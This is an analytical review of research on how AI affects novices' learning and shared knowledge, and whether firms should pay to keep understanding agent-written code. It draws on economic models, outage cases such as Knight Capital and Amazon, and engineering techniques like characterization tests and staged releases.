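AI doesn't always stop beginners from learning. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors who had trained in colonoscopy with AI to doctors who had trained without it. Those who had trained with AI later did better, perhaps because the software had shown them what to look for. But the study had only six doctors, so the result could easily be due to differences between the doctors themselves rather than their training.

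Many economists worry less about trainees who use AI than about people who never get a job in which to learn, or who get one that teaches them less. Much professional skill is tacit, or hard to put into words, and newcomers pick it up by working beside experts, as Naur thought programmers do. In *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, the economist Ide (2025) models what happens when machines take over the routine work that lets newcomers learn this way.

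In the model, people work for two periods, first as novices and then as experts. An expert runs a project by combining their own skill with N routine tasks. Machines do I of these tasks and novices do the rest, so each project needs N − I novices. A novice who works for an expert becomes exactly as skilled as that expert.

Ide assumes that each project needs more than one novice. Since there are as many novices as experts, only the best experts can find enough novices to run projects, and only their skills survive. If a project needs 1.7 novices, the top 59% of experts train the entire next generation. In the long run, output grows from one generation to the next by a factor of

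1 + g = (N − I)^θ

where g is the growth rate and θ is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher when the best experts are further ahead of the rest.

Ide illustrates this with N = 2.7, I = 1 and θ = 0.5, which gives growth of about 30% per generation. A better machine then takes over another 0.5 of the tasks. Each project now needs only 1.2 novices, so the top 83% of experts are needed to employ them all. Every novice still has work, but some now learn from weaker experts, and growth falls to about 10%.

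By Ide's formula, output in this example rises 68% as soon as the machine arrives, because the machine is twice as productive as a novice and more experts can run projects. But the slower growth cancels the gain in about three generations. After four generations, output is 16% lower than it would have been without the machine.

Everyone in this model chooses sensibly. The best experts use the machine because they produce more with it. Novices would pay to learn from these experts, but have no savings, and lenders can't verify tacit skill or repossess it if a borrower defaults. Wages can't fall below zero, so novices can offer only their labour in exchange for training. The best experts therefore have no reason to take full account of what their trainees would later have produced and taught to others.

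The result depends heavily on the assumption that an expert can run only one project at a time. Ide shows that if machines save experts enough time, the best experts can run more projects and train more novices in total, and growth speeds up. Growth also rises if technology creates enough new work for novices. If machines take over only tasks that never taught anyone much, novices' training need not suffer. Ide also leaves open the possibility that AI could teach tacit skills itself.

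### What the hiring figures can show

In a June 2026 revision of the paper, Ide reviews research on junior jobs. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that firms using generative AI had cut junior employment by 9% relative to firms that didn't use it, with no effect on senior staff. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a 16% relative decline in early-career employment in the occupations most exposed to AI. In 2026, Atkinson and Yamco reported that young workers' share of employment had fallen in exposed sectors.

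Other researchers disagree. Johnston and Makridis found that jobs and wages for younger workers grew as AI spread, although Brynjolfsson's team thinks that study's data may be too coarse to show the decline. In 2026, Humlum and Vestergaard found that chatbots were widely used in Denmark and had changed people's tasks, but had little measurable effect on earnings.

Even if everyone agreed that junior hiring had fallen, that would not prove that young people were learning less. Ide's argument is about whom they learn from, and none of these studies yet tracks where the affected workers went. Press reports describe some graduates joining smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them. That would fit the model, but a few reports can't show how common this is.

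There is better evidence that a poor start can have lasting effects. Ide cites Arellano-Bover's finding that people who entered work in bad economic times had lower skills as adults, despite getting more formal education. At a large American company, Emanuel and colleagues found that younger engineers who worked in the same place as experienced colleagues received more feedback and later wrote better code. Both findings suggest that classrooms and practice alone don't replace what newcomers learn from the people around them at work, though neither is about AI.

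### How learning less can shrink what everyone knows

In Ide's model, knowledge passes from an expert to the novices who work for them. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, consider general knowledge, which a whole community shares, and distinguish it from knowledge of a particular case. Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026), an MIT summary of their work, gives investing as an example. An investor needs to know how shares differ from government bonds, but also how much risk they can bear and when they will need the money.

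People often learn how to solve their own problem and something others can use at the same time. A programmer who tracks down a rare bug mainly wants to repair their own system, but if they post an explanation online, it helps everyone who meets the bug later. The programmer does all the work and gains little from helping others. In the model, people ignore the benefit to others when they decide how hard to work.

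In the model, AI gives advice about the particular case. The programmer gets a fix without working out the cause, and the investor gets a suitable portfolio without reading about bonds. Both sensibly make less effort, and at first both may get better results, but they also add less to shared knowledge.

The model tracks the stock of general knowledge, X, which measures how precisely the community understands the world. It changes from one period to the next according to

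1/X(next) = 1/(X + λE) + Σ²

where E is the community's total effort, λ is the general knowledge that each unit of effort yields, and Σ² is the rate at which changes in the world make old knowledge out of date.

Suppose X is 4, people's effort adds 1, and Σ² is 0.05. The right-hand side is 1/5 + 0.05 = 0.25, so X stays at 4 in the next period. If AI leads people to halve their effort, X drops to about 3.7, and would eventually settle at about 2.9 if effort fell no further. But in the model, general knowledge makes it worth learning about a particular case, so when general knowledge declines, people cut their effort again.

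Whether knowledge then collapses depends on how strongly effort responds to its reward, which economists call its elasticity. If people cut their effort by less than 4% when the reward falls by 1%, knowledge settles at a lower level but doesn't disappear. If they cut it by more than 4%, a community that starts with too little knowledge loses all of it, and so does one that starts with plenty once the AI's advice is accurate enough. Acemoglu and colleagues find that, in both cases, better advice makes people worse off in the long run beyond some level of accuracy. They therefore consider deliberately making AI's advice less precise, though they also show that better ways of sharing human knowledge always help.

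In *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) object that Acemoglu and colleagues never estimated the elasticity their model depends on. Kallel and El Louadi expect curiosity, professional standards and obligations at work to keep some people learning even when AI could give them the answer. Acemoglu and colleagues accept part of this, noting that compulsory medical training, for example, guarantees a minimum of effort. The figure of four is useful because it shows how sharply people would have to react for knowledge to collapse completely, but knowledge could shrink a good deal without collapsing.

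Advice about a particular case may also have value without general knowledge, since a patient can recover by taking the right drug without knowing how it works. Acemoglu and colleagues assume it has none, and give the example of a doctor who observes a patient's symptoms but doesn't understand the disease. If AI's advice is good enough to follow without understanding it, people lose less when their general knowledge declines, at least until they need to recognise bad advice.

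Kallel and El Louadi also criticise the assumption that AI creates no general knowledge of its own. Acemoglu and colleagues relax this assumption in one version of their model, intended for fields such as formal proof, where a computer can check whether a result is right. In that version, general knowledge never falls to zero and is higher when AI discovers more. More accurate personal advice still reduces human effort and lowers total general knowledge, unless AI discoveries can fully replace what people would have learned.

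In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins raises a different objection, that the model leaves out older people who stay on alongside the young. Each generation decides once how much to learn and is then replaced. Robbins argues that including older people would change the results about collapse. Ide's model includes two generations at once, and its results suggest that older people protect knowledge only if the young still get to work with those who know the most.

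Some of the best evidence that the common stock of knowledge is shrinking comes from Stack Overflow, a public website where programmers answer each other's questions. Kallel and El Louadi cite a study by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, who found that the number of questions fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT appeared, relative to comparable sites and to regions where access to ChatGPT was restricted. Kallel and El Louadi's model predicts this decline, but programmers may be doing the same reasoning in private chats and company documents, where researchers can't count it. They may also be spending the time they save on harder problems and sharing what they find. Kallel and El Louadi say the model's central mechanism would fail if researchers found people doing this systematically.

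## What understanding is worth to a business

A firm whose AI agents write its software has to decide how much to spend on understanding that software. It usually counts only its own costs and savings, which don't include the knowledge society loses when people stop learning. So the second premise, that this loss matters because people can no longer repair, judge or redirect the work, could be true in general without giving a particular firm a reason to spend money on understanding.

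### The commercial objection

Large, profitable firms were running on code that nobody fully understood long before AI, and Goedecke argues that they are right to. Employers pay engineers to adopt the employer's values, he writes, and an accurate picture of the codebase is only one of those. He lists other things that make a program harder to understand, such as letting colleagues change it, quit or move teams, installing security updates, using outside libraries, and adding features the law requires, like data protection. No sensible firm would ban all of these to protect its engineers' understanding, and giving up some understanding to deliver faster with agents could be another reasonable trade.

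Some engineers argue that understanding is different from a firm's other values because nobody can achieve those without it. Goedecke replies that people could say the same of readability or correctness, and firms compromise on those all the time. Hartikainen, who defended Naur against him, objects that a firm can't trade understanding against its other values because those values are part of the theory of the program. But as Goedecke points out, keeping a program simple enough to understand is a goal in itself. A firm gives up some of that simplicity whenever it adds a complication to please a customer. If a restaurant chain will pay for a bill splitter that handles gift cards and three currencies, the firm may sensibly build it even though its engineers will find the program harder to follow.

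In *Three kinds of turpetine*, a set of notes on running software teams, an executive recalls many fellow executives who could choose projects, hire people and settle disputes without knowing in detail how their own software worked. But the executive warns that choosing the right problems gets harder the further an executive is from the technology, especially when the software doesn't behave as a reasonable person would expect.

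Goedecke thinks AI makes it harder for engineers to build a detailed theory of a program, but quickly gives them a partial theory and helps them do more with it. Other companies have kept using Bun since the rewrite, which also fits his view that a product can do well commercially while its developers understand less of it.

### Partial, distributed and absent understanding

The objection is strong when understanding is partial. The review *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* points out that a gap in one person's knowledge becomes a problem only when nobody else covers it. Most of the large companies Goedecke defends probably have that understanding spread across their staff most of the time. Engineers can revive a codebase that nobody knows, but this takes time, and a firm may have to do it during an outage.

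Agent-written code tends to be understood by no one. When a person writes code, they usually understand it that day, even if they soon forget it. An agent can write, test and release code that no one has ever understood. A practitioner quoted in the review says that when a senior engineer leaves, their knowledge survives in notes, messages and colleagues' memories, but when an AI session ends, its knowledge is "simply gone".

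Firms can resist this tendency. The person who asked for the code knows what it is for. In the experiment by Oertel and colleagues, people also knew code they had made with AI much better than code they had never seen. If that person reads the code, the firm understands it at least partly. The risk is greatest where agents take instructions from other agents and people approve the results without reading them, as may be happening with some of the changes to Bun.

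There is no good measure of how much code has reached that state. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports a survey of 300 engineering leaders at large American and British companies by Undo, which sells debugging tools. The leaders said 35% of AI-generated code goes into use before their teams fully comprehend it. But most old code would also fail a standard of full comprehension, and the figure doesn't separate code that one engineer half understands from code that nobody understands at all.

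A firm may not notice when its engineers lose understanding of their software. Osmani (2026), in *Comprehension Debt*, argues that managers reward output because they can see it, and that their measures don't show what engineers understand. Osmani expects the engineers who still understand the whole system to become more valuable as they become scarcer. His argument explains why a firm might spend too little on understanding even when it would pay, since the firm can see the time engineers spend on it every week, but much of the benefit comes from avoiding problems.

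### A rule for deciding

A firm should pay K a year to keep its understanding of a program if

K < (F₀L₀ − F₁L₁) + N(C₀ − C₁)

K is the cost of the time engineers spend reading, reviewing and explaining code that agents could have released without them, plus anything the firm loses from the delay. F is the number of serious failures the firm expects a year, and L is the average loss from each. N is the number of changes the firm makes a year, and C is the average cost of each. Subscript 0 means a team that doesn't understand the program, and 1 means a team that does. The first bracket is the expected saving on failures, which may become rarer, cheaper or both. The second part is the saving on later changes.

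Suppose a company with eight engineers sells the bill splitter to restaurants. All the numbers here are invented. Each engineer costs £120,000 a year and spends a tenth of their time keeping up with what the agents have written, so K is £96,000. That effort cuts the expected number of serious failures from two a year to an average of one and a half, and the cost of each from £60,000 to £40,000, because somebody knows where to look. The expected cost of failures therefore falls from £120,000 to £60,000 a year, a saving of £60,000. The company also makes 200 changes a year, and each costs £500 if somebody already knows the code and £750 if they have to work it out first, so understanding saves another £50,000. The total saving is £110,000, which is £14,000 more than the understanding costs.

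The margin is small enough that modest changes in the company's situation reverse the answer.

| Situation | Saved on failures | Saved on changes | Total saved | K | Worth paying? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | £60,000 | £50,000 | £110,000 | £96,000 | Yes |
| Customers bear half of each loss | £30,000 | £50,000 | £80,000 | £96,000 | No |
| Product closes after three months | £15,000 | £5,000 | £20,000 | £24,000 | No |
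| Agents make most repairs and changes | £30,000 | £10,000 | £40,000 | £96,000 | No |
| The same, plus a rare failure that agents can't fix | £105,000 | £10,000 | £115,000 | £96,000 | Yes |

### When customers bear the loss

In the original example, the company pays for everything that goes wrong. In practice, a restaurant that can't take payments on a Friday night bears some of the loss itself. If customers bear half of each loss, understanding saves the company only £30,000 on failures, so the company stops paying for it. The company and its customers together would still be £14,000 better off if it did pay.

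The company has more reason to pay if its contracts promise compensation or if unhappy customers leave, but neither is certain. A spring 2026 blog post, *Life comes at you fast*, noted that Claude Code had fallen to "one nine" of availability over 60 days, meaning it worked less than 99% of the time. That is equivalent to more than 14 hours of outage, and users had to wait or work without it. The author thinks AI has made software development more productive but hasn't yet improved reliability to a similar degree. The post doesn't show that code nobody understood caused these outages.

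### When the product won't last

If the company builds the bill splitter for a summer food festival and closes it after three months, it pays a quarter of K and gets a quarter of the saving on failures. But it saves much less on changes, because a product that is about to close needs fewer of them. With 20 changes instead of the usual 50 a quarter, the company spends £24,000 to save a total of £20,000. The real balance would probably be worse, since engineers have to spend time learning a program before their knowledge is useful.

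The programmer Steve Krouse, quoted by Willison, recommends vibe coding for prototypes and throwaway projects because, he says, "It's only legacy code if you have to maintain it!" The engineer Charity Majors, whom Willison (2026) also quotes, goes too far in saying that AI has made code in general "disposable and regenerable", because some programs have years of customers' data and habits attached to them. Firms are also bad at deleting old code. The code that ruined Knight Capital's trading in 2012 had been out of use since 2003 but was still on its computers.

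### When agents can make the repairs

An agent that can find a fault in unfamiliar code reduces how much money a team loses by not understanding it. In the fourth row of the table, a failure costs a team that doesn't understand the code £45,000 instead of £60,000, and not knowing the code adds only £50 to each change. Understanding then saves £40,000, well below its cost.

Some teams may already be in this position. *The Kitchen Loop* (2026) describes agents that repeatedly tested and changed two working systems. In seven weeks, people and agents merged at least 1,094 changes at about $0.38 each, with more than 13,000 tests and no reported regressions. At that price, agents could make many attempts for the cost of one engineer's morning. However, the team reported its own results, and seven weeks is too short to show how years of such changes affect a design.

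Krouse compares asking AI to fix code you don't understand to paying off one credit card with another. The comparison fits when the agent gets the cause wrong, but not when it repairs the fault properly, because then nothing is left to fix. In Undo's survey, 93% of the leaders said an AI hallucination had led to a wrong diagnosis of a problem, although the figure doesn't show how often this happened at each company.

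For the last row, suppose the company can expect one failure every 20 years that agents can't fix. It would cost £2 million if nobody understood the system and £500,000 if somebody understood it well enough to contain the failure quickly. Understanding would save £1.5 million per failure, or £75,000 a year on average, so it is again worth paying for. If such failures come every 40 years, the saving falls to £37,500 a year and understanding is not worth paying for. A company that has existed for five years can't tell from its own records which rate is right.

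A firm can, however, pay to understand only part of its program. One practitioner in the review singles out logins, payments, deleting data and moving databases as code that needs a strong human owner. Suppose the payment code accounts for £45,000 of the saving on failures, and for a quarter of the changes and of the reading. Even if customers bear half the losses, understanding just that code saves the firm £35,000 and costs it £24,000. For most firms, applying the rule to one part of the program at a time is more useful than applying it to a million lines at once.

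### Code owners, departures and defects

Before coding agents existed, researchers were studying whether software fails more often when fewer people know it well. In *Don't Touch My Code!* (2011), Bird, Nagappan and colleagues examined the component files of Windows Vista and Windows 7. For each component, they counted the minor contributors, who had each made less than 5% of the changes, and measured ownership as the share of changes made by the most active contributor.

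Wilson (2011), in a review also called *Don't Touch My Code!*, reprints their correlations, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In Vista, the number of minor contributors correlated at 0.86 with failures before release and 0.70 with failures afterwards. In Windows 7, the correlations were 0.93 and 0.25. Bigger components have more contributors and more faults, but the relationship remained after Bird and colleagues allowed for size, complexity and amount of change. Ownership was less strongly related to failures. Components with a stronger main owner had fewer failures in Vista, but in Windows 7 the correlation with failures after release was only −0.02, which could easily be chance. Many Windows 7 components had no reported failures at the time, which made any relationship harder to see.

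A later study of open-source projects raised doubts about the result. Greiler, Herzig and Czerwonka (2015), in *Code Ownership and Software Quality*, then repeated the work on four Microsoft products, including Office and Exchange, and again found that ownership was related to quality. Typically, 74% of the source files their model flagged using ownership had contained a bug, but it flagged only 38% of the faulty files. The relationship is unlikely to exist only because buggy code needs more people to fix it, since the researchers didn't count bug fixes when they measured ownership. They thought bug fixes were a poor guide to who owns code, and got very similar results when they included them. They still warn that the correlation doesn't prove cause.

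Staff turnover more closely resembles a loss of understanding. In *Organizational Volatility and Its Effects on Software*, Aranda (2011) reviews a 2010 study by Audris Mockus of one large software project. Customers were more likely to report defects in code from parts of the organisation that people had recently left. Newcomers did not seem to increase defects, perhaps because they began with simple tasks. Measures of organisational change explained more than 20% of the variation in how fault-prone the code was, though technical complexity mattered more.

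These studies make it plausible that losing the people who know a program leads to defects, but they don't measure knowledge directly, and their measures work badly for agents. By those measures, the automated account that made far more changes to Bun than Sumner did would probably count as a very strong owner. But an agent without memory keeps no knowledge of the program after a change, so it could also be counted as a contributor who leaves the company each time.

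*Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) directly compares code from five commercial agents with code from comparable human contributors, following 37,623 proposed changes through review and 90 days of maintenance. No agent's code needed more maintenance per line than people's, and the agents' code overall had fewer signs of security problems. Developers reversed changes by the agent Codex half as often as human changes, and those by the agent Devin 1.3 times as often.

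This is good news for firms that use agents, but total maintenance can still grow. If agents triple the amount of code and each line needs as much work as before, the firm has three times as much maintenance to do. And 90 days may be too short to see the harm from forgetting, since the people who requested a change may still remember why they wanted it.

### Knight Capital's forgotten code

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million in 2012 after accidentally reviving code it had stopped using nine years earlier. This account comes from *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), by Knight's regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

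Knight had a program that split customers' large orders into small ones and sent them to the market. An old feature, Power Peg, counted the shares it had bought or sold and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005, engineers moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked. After that change, Power Peg would keep sending orders even when the customer's order had been filled.

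In July 2012, Knight installed new code meant to replace Power Peg, reusing the yes-or-no setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the installation. Before the market opened on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as warnings, and nobody acted on them.

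When trading began, seven servers worked correctly and the eighth ran Power Peg. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into four million trades in 154 stocks. Knight's staff tried to fix the live system by removing the new code from the seven working servers. That made the problem worse, because those servers then ran Power Peg too.

Knight took the trading loss itself, but its trades also hurt some other traders. In 37 stocks, prices moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up over half the volume, so some traders got worse prices and others got better ones. Knight later agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges, according to the SEC (2013), less than 3% of what it had already lost.

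People wrote and installed all of this code, so the case isn't evidence about whether agents are careful. It does show how much money a company can lose when its staff don't understand its software, although the SEC mainly criticized Knight's controls. A second technician could have found the missed server. Retesting in 2005 could have exposed the broken counter. Knight had also set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but hadn't connected the limit to anything that would stop trading. These precautions would have cost far less than having someone understand the whole system. Understanding would have helped most once the failure began, when the staff had to choose a fix and chose one that multiplied the damage.

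Knight's history also shows how badly a firm can misjudge L, the loss from a failure. In October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk accidentally used test data in the real market. The SEC criticised the firm for making changes that would prevent only that exact mistake. A manager who used the 2011 loss to estimate the next one would have underestimated it by a factor of about 60.

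### Amazon's outages in March 2026

In March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had several serious outages in one week. For six hours, one outage kept millions of customers from checking out, seeing prices or using their accounts, according to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*. Fortune (2026) reports that the Financial Times saw two versions of an internal document about a pattern of incidents. The first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor, and the second left this out.

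Amazon says that none of the outages involved AI-written code, contrary to news reports that blamed it. It says the outages had separate causes and only one involved AI tools. In that one, an engineer followed wrong advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon doesn't say which outage this was. It says the cause was "unrelated to AI" and blames a user error that its systems allowed to spread too widely.

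Amazon's description of the cause is hard to accept as it stands, because the engineer's mistake was to believe an AI tool. But neither account shows that AI-written code brought down the site. If Amazon's version is right, the incident is a clearer example of missing understanding than of bad code. The tool relied on an outdated document, and the engineer didn't know the system well enough to notice a mistake that an experienced colleague might have recognised in seconds.

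According to another Fortune (2026) article, smaller teams can absorb mistakes, while one bad release at Amazon can affect millions of customers. L in the decision rule is therefore much larger for Amazon, so it could justify spending much more on understanding than a start-up could.

Outages that people blame on AI, or suspect it of causing, also need to be compared with outages that have other causes. In November 2026, failures hit Microsoft, American airports and several other organisations within days. Woodruff (2026), in *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It*, recounts Microsoft's explanation that a faulty fix from July had been running worldwide for over three months, and that AI agents had nothing to do with the outage. Forlini (2026), in *A failure of implementation*, links some of that month's outages to patches that IT teams had rushed out to fix security flaws found by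 AI. If AI keeps finding flaws at this rate, firms will have to make urgent changes to old code more often, and knowing how that code works will become more valuable.

### Delivery speed and stability in 2026

Firms with agents don't deliver new software nearly as fast as the agents write it. One might expect a smaller gap if understanding had little commercial value. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) cites a study of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who estimate that autonomous agents increase recorded code changes by 180% but releases by only 30%. By those figures, each release would contain about twice as many changes as before.

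In Undo's survey, 79% of leaders said they released software no faster than before AI. They reported that their engineers spent 16.9 hours a week debugging and 9.8 hours producing code. In a survey by the software company Atlassian, covered in InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026), the share of developers who reported saving ten or more hours a week with AI fell from 68% to 26% in a year.

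People still need to understand what they are releasing, and that could be holding delivery back. But code also has to go through testing and approval, and customers may not want three times as many features. None of these sources measures what the teams understood, so they don't show which of these explanations are right.

The evidence on stability is mixed. DORA, a Google research programme that studies how teams deliver software, found in 2025 that teams using more AI delivered more but had less stable software. *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game*, a blog post by 7ynk3r (2026), summarises a 2026 DORA report in which incidents per proposed change rose by 242% and monthly incidents by nearly 60%. These two figures can hardly describe the same teams, because the number of proposed changes would have had to fall by half while AI was increasing output. DORA's model provides a figure that is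 easier to interpret, a rise from 5% to 6% in the share of changes that cause a failure. A team that also went from 100 changes a month to 150 would have nine failures a month instead of five.

More recent data suggest that some of this damage is temporary. CircleCI, which sells automated testing, analysed more than 22 million runs of its customers' tests and builds from August 2026. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem*, in its newsletter Confident Commit (2026), reports that success rates for teams' main code had recovered from a five-year low and that developers were repairing failures sooner. Teams were also running more checks each time, but most were still not delivering any faster. CircleCI's earlier 2026 report, summarised in daily.dev's *5 key takeaways from the 2026 State of Software Delivery*, found that average activity had grown by 59% in a year but that the top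 5% of teams accounted for most of the gain.

The recovery gives some support to Goedecke's side, since teams seem to have become more stable by checking more, and nothing suggests that they came to understand more. DORA's 2025 findings also suggest why the same tools help some firms more than others. Teams gained from AI when they had quick feedback and loosely coupled software, so they could change one part without disturbing the rest (Google Cloud, 2025). Teams with slow processes and tightly connected systems gained little or nothing. An engineer working on a well-separated part can work safely while knowing less about the rest, so a firm can reduce how much its engineers need to understand by changing how it builds and checks its software.

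## How engineers change code that nobody understands

Engineers have long had techniques for safely changing programs they only partly understand. Each technique lets them do without one kind of knowledge, such as how a part works inside or how a change will affect customers, as long as they have something else to rely on. Teams now use these techniques and some newer ones on agent-written code.

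### Boundaries that hide what lies behind them

In 1972, the computer scientist David Parnas asked how best to divide a program into modules, the separate parts that different people can work on. One of his examples was a small program that indexes lines of text by reading them, making rearranged copies, sorting these and printing the result. The obvious division gives each step its own module, but most of the modules then depend on how the program stores the lines, so changing the storage means changing all of them. Parnas recommended listing the decisions that are likely to change and hiding each one inside a single module. If one module hides how the lines are stored, the others request a line through a fixed set of commands and keep working when the storage changes.

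A good boundary between parts of a program lets an engineer use a part by knowing what it does, without knowing how it works. For example, someone redesigning an online shop's checkout page can send the order to a shipping-fee function and display the fee it returns. This only works if somebody has accurately described what the function does, including what happens when something goes wrong. Whoever draws the boundaries also has to predict well what will change, which requires a good understanding of the program and its purpose.

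Boundaries fail when people rely on behaviour that nobody promised. *Maintainability in the age of coding agents* cites Hyrum's law, a programmers' saying that with enough users, every observable behaviour of a program will have somebody depending on it, even its speed or the order in which it lists items. A new module can therefore meet its written specification and still break somebody's program.

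Agents can also weaken a boundary by adding code around it. In the talk *The Friction Is Your Judgment* (AI Engineer, 2026), Ronacher and his colleague Cristina Poncela Cubeiro describe an AI assistant she had worked on, with three clear stages for receiving a message, passing it to an agent and handling the output. The code within each stage was fairly orderly, but between the stages agents had added conversions and extra information that let the program behave in ways nobody had designed. Their company now enforces some of its boundaries with automatic checks. For example, all database queries must go through one place, so that an agent changing a query doesn't overlook a copy elsewhere.

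### A shipping fee that nobody can explain

Suppose an online shop calculates its shipping fee with the following function, and the person who wrote it has left.

```
shipping_fee(order):
    if any product code in the order starts with 9: return £8
    if the order total is £50 or more: return £0
    otherwise: return £4
```

Most of this is easy to follow. Shipping costs £4, or nothing for orders of £50 or more. But if the order contains a product whose code starts with 9, shipping costs £8 however large the order is. Neither the comments nor the project's history explains why.

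An engineer who has to change this function can start with characterization tests, which the programmer Michael Feathers described in his 2004 book *Working Effectively with Legacy Code*. A characterization test records what existing code does, whether or not that behavior is correct. The engineer writes a test with a guess as the expected answer, runs it, sees from the failure what the function returns, and makes that result the expected answer.

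| Order total | Contains a code starting with 9? | Recorded fee |
|---|---|---|
| £20 | No | £4 |
| £49.99 | No | £4 |
| £50 | No | £0 |
| £20 | Yes | £8 |
| £80 | Yes | £8 |

The engineer can now change the function without knowing what it is supposed to do, because the tests record what it did before. To write them, the engineer has to run the function separately from the rest of the program, and Feathers spends much of his book on small, safe changes that make this possible in tangled code. If the engineer had never tried a code starting with 9, the tests would not cover the exception and would not catch a change to it.

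The shop's owner first asks for free shipping on orders of £40 or more. While making the change, the engineer happens to move the free-shipping check to the top. The £49.99 order now ships free, as the owner wanted, so the engineer updates its test. But the £80 order with a 9 code also ships free, and its test fails. The engineer moves the check back, which keeps the exception in place, though nobody knows yet what it is for.

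The owner then asks for next-day delivery at £10. The engineer adds it as a flat fee for any order, and all five tests pass, because none of them involves next-day delivery. The engineer writes a sixth test, which checks that an £80 order with a 9 code costs £10 to send next day, and it also passes.

A week later, the courier begins returning parcels. Products with codes starting with 9 contain lithium batteries. The courier charges extra to carry them by road, which explains the £8. Its next-day parcels travel by air, and it refuses to carry these products that way, so the shop has been selling a service it can't provide. The function does what the engineer intended, and the sixth test only checked it against the engineer's guess that the exception didn't matter for next-day delivery. More tests based on the same guess would also have passed. Asking the warehouse staff about those products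 might have revealed the problem.

Characterization tests can also preserve a rule after the reason for it is gone. If the courier had dropped its battery charge two years earlier, the shop would be overcharging its customers, and two of the tests would fail when somebody corrected the fee.

### Comparing, replacing and releasing in stages

When a program's behaviour is meant to stay the same, engineers can run the old and new versions on the same inputs and look for differences. The shop could run last year's orders through both versions of its shipping function and examine every order whose fees differ. This would cover combinations that nobody thought to test. Bun's team relied on a similar comparison, using tests written for the old version.

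Huang, Liang and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Persistent recursive worlds enable autonomous software evolution*. They had agents translate parts of MESA, a program that simulates how stars evolve, from the language Fortran into Rust. On six calculations, the two versions agreed exactly or to within about three parts in a billion. A closer check found a larger difference, which came from the Fortran version doing some intermediate steps at lower precision. When these steps used higher precision, the results matched exactly. The old version is therefore a reliable guide to what the program used to do, but somebody still has to decide whether that was right. It also can't be used to check a new feature like next-day delivery, because the old function has no answer to compare.

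Engineers can also replace a large system piece by piece, so they never have to understand all of it at once. The shop might move British orders to new code and leave foreign orders on the old code for a month. If something breaks, the piece that changed last is the likely cause. The program needs a point where it can send each order to either version, and both versions have to handle shared data, such as customer accounts, in the same way. This method can miss faults that appear only when two new pieces work together. If the team gives up halfway, it has two systems to understand.

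In a staged release, the shop gives the new version to a small share of its customers, watches for trouble and gradually increases the share. If something goes wrong, it rolls back, returning everyone to the old version. The engineers don't have to predict every effect of a change, because they can observe the effects on a few customers first. But rare faults take a long time to appear. Suppose the shop takes 20,000 orders a day and a fault affects one order in 10,000. If 1% of orders, or 200 a day, go through the new version, the fault will appear about once in 50 days, compared with twice a day after the full release.

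Somebody also has to monitor the right thing, because the shop's software might report no errors while returned parcels pile up in the warehouse. Rolling back the code also doesn't reverse what it has already done. Ronacher gives the example of a program that can't read its settings, uses the defaults and writes incorrect records to a database for two hours before anyone notices. The team could restore the old code quickly, but the records would still be wrong. The old version can also be dangerous, as it was at Knight Capital.

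### Why programmers don't read a compiler's output

Compiler output is the best-known example of code that people trust without reading. In *Cognitive Debt and the Future of Programming*, Vivek Haldar argues that people are coming to treat agent-written code the same way. He thinks this has already happened for some kinds of app, where the written specification is the real source and people can discard the code and generate it again. He concedes that agents are not yet reliable enough for this in most cases.

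Programmers have good reasons to trust compilers. A language such as C has a published standard, so when a program misbehaves, people can usually work out whether the programmer or the compiler is at fault. A compiler normally produces the same output from the same source and settings, so its developers can reproduce a fault and fix it for everyone. People have also used and tested the major compilers for decades.

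Some of the toughest compiler tests use random programs. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) introduced Csmith, which generates random but valid C programs. Regehr (2026), one of its creators, explains that Csmith can't predict what its programs should print. Testers therefore compile each program in two ways, such as with two different compilers, and compare the results. If the results differ, at least one is wrong. In three years, the team reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every compiler it tested silently produced wrong code for some valid programs.

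Csmith eventually stopped finding bugs in the leading compilers GCC and LLVM, but Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr (2020) note that other methods later found many more. Every generator tends to produce certain kinds of program, so it never tests some parts of the compiler.

AI has made such bugs much easier to find. In *Finding Miscompiles for Fun, Not Profit*, Lebar (2026) describes spending more than $10,000 in one afternoon on agents that read LLVM's code and reported hundreds of plausible bugs. He had checked only about 30 of them when he wrote, and some reports were mistaken, but at least one bug was serious and could occasionally corrupt a program's data without warning. Programmers can tolerate bugs like these because ordinary programs seldom trigger them and a fix reaches everybody.

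A few compilers also have a mathematical proof behind them. CompCert, a C compiler, has a computer-checked proof that its translation preserves the meaning of a program. The Csmith team found errors in CompCert too, but only in parts that the proof didn't cover.

Agent-written code has no equivalent of a language standard. The instruction "Add next-day delivery for £10" leaves open what to do about batteries, and no published document settles it. Somebody could write a specification precise enough to settle every such question, but *Maintainability in the age of coding agents* points out that programmers already call this coding. Agents can also produce different programs from the same specification, and customers may depend on behaviour that only the first program had. People have also already tested the old code in real use, and they would have to start again with its replacement.

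Testing a compiler gives people reason to trust it with programs they haven't written yet, but testing one agent-written program is much weaker evidence about the next. Haldar is most convincing about small apps whose owners can easily see whether they work. Even there, the owner's trust comes from checking that particular app, whereas compiler users can rely on other people's checks.

### Anthropic's C compiler

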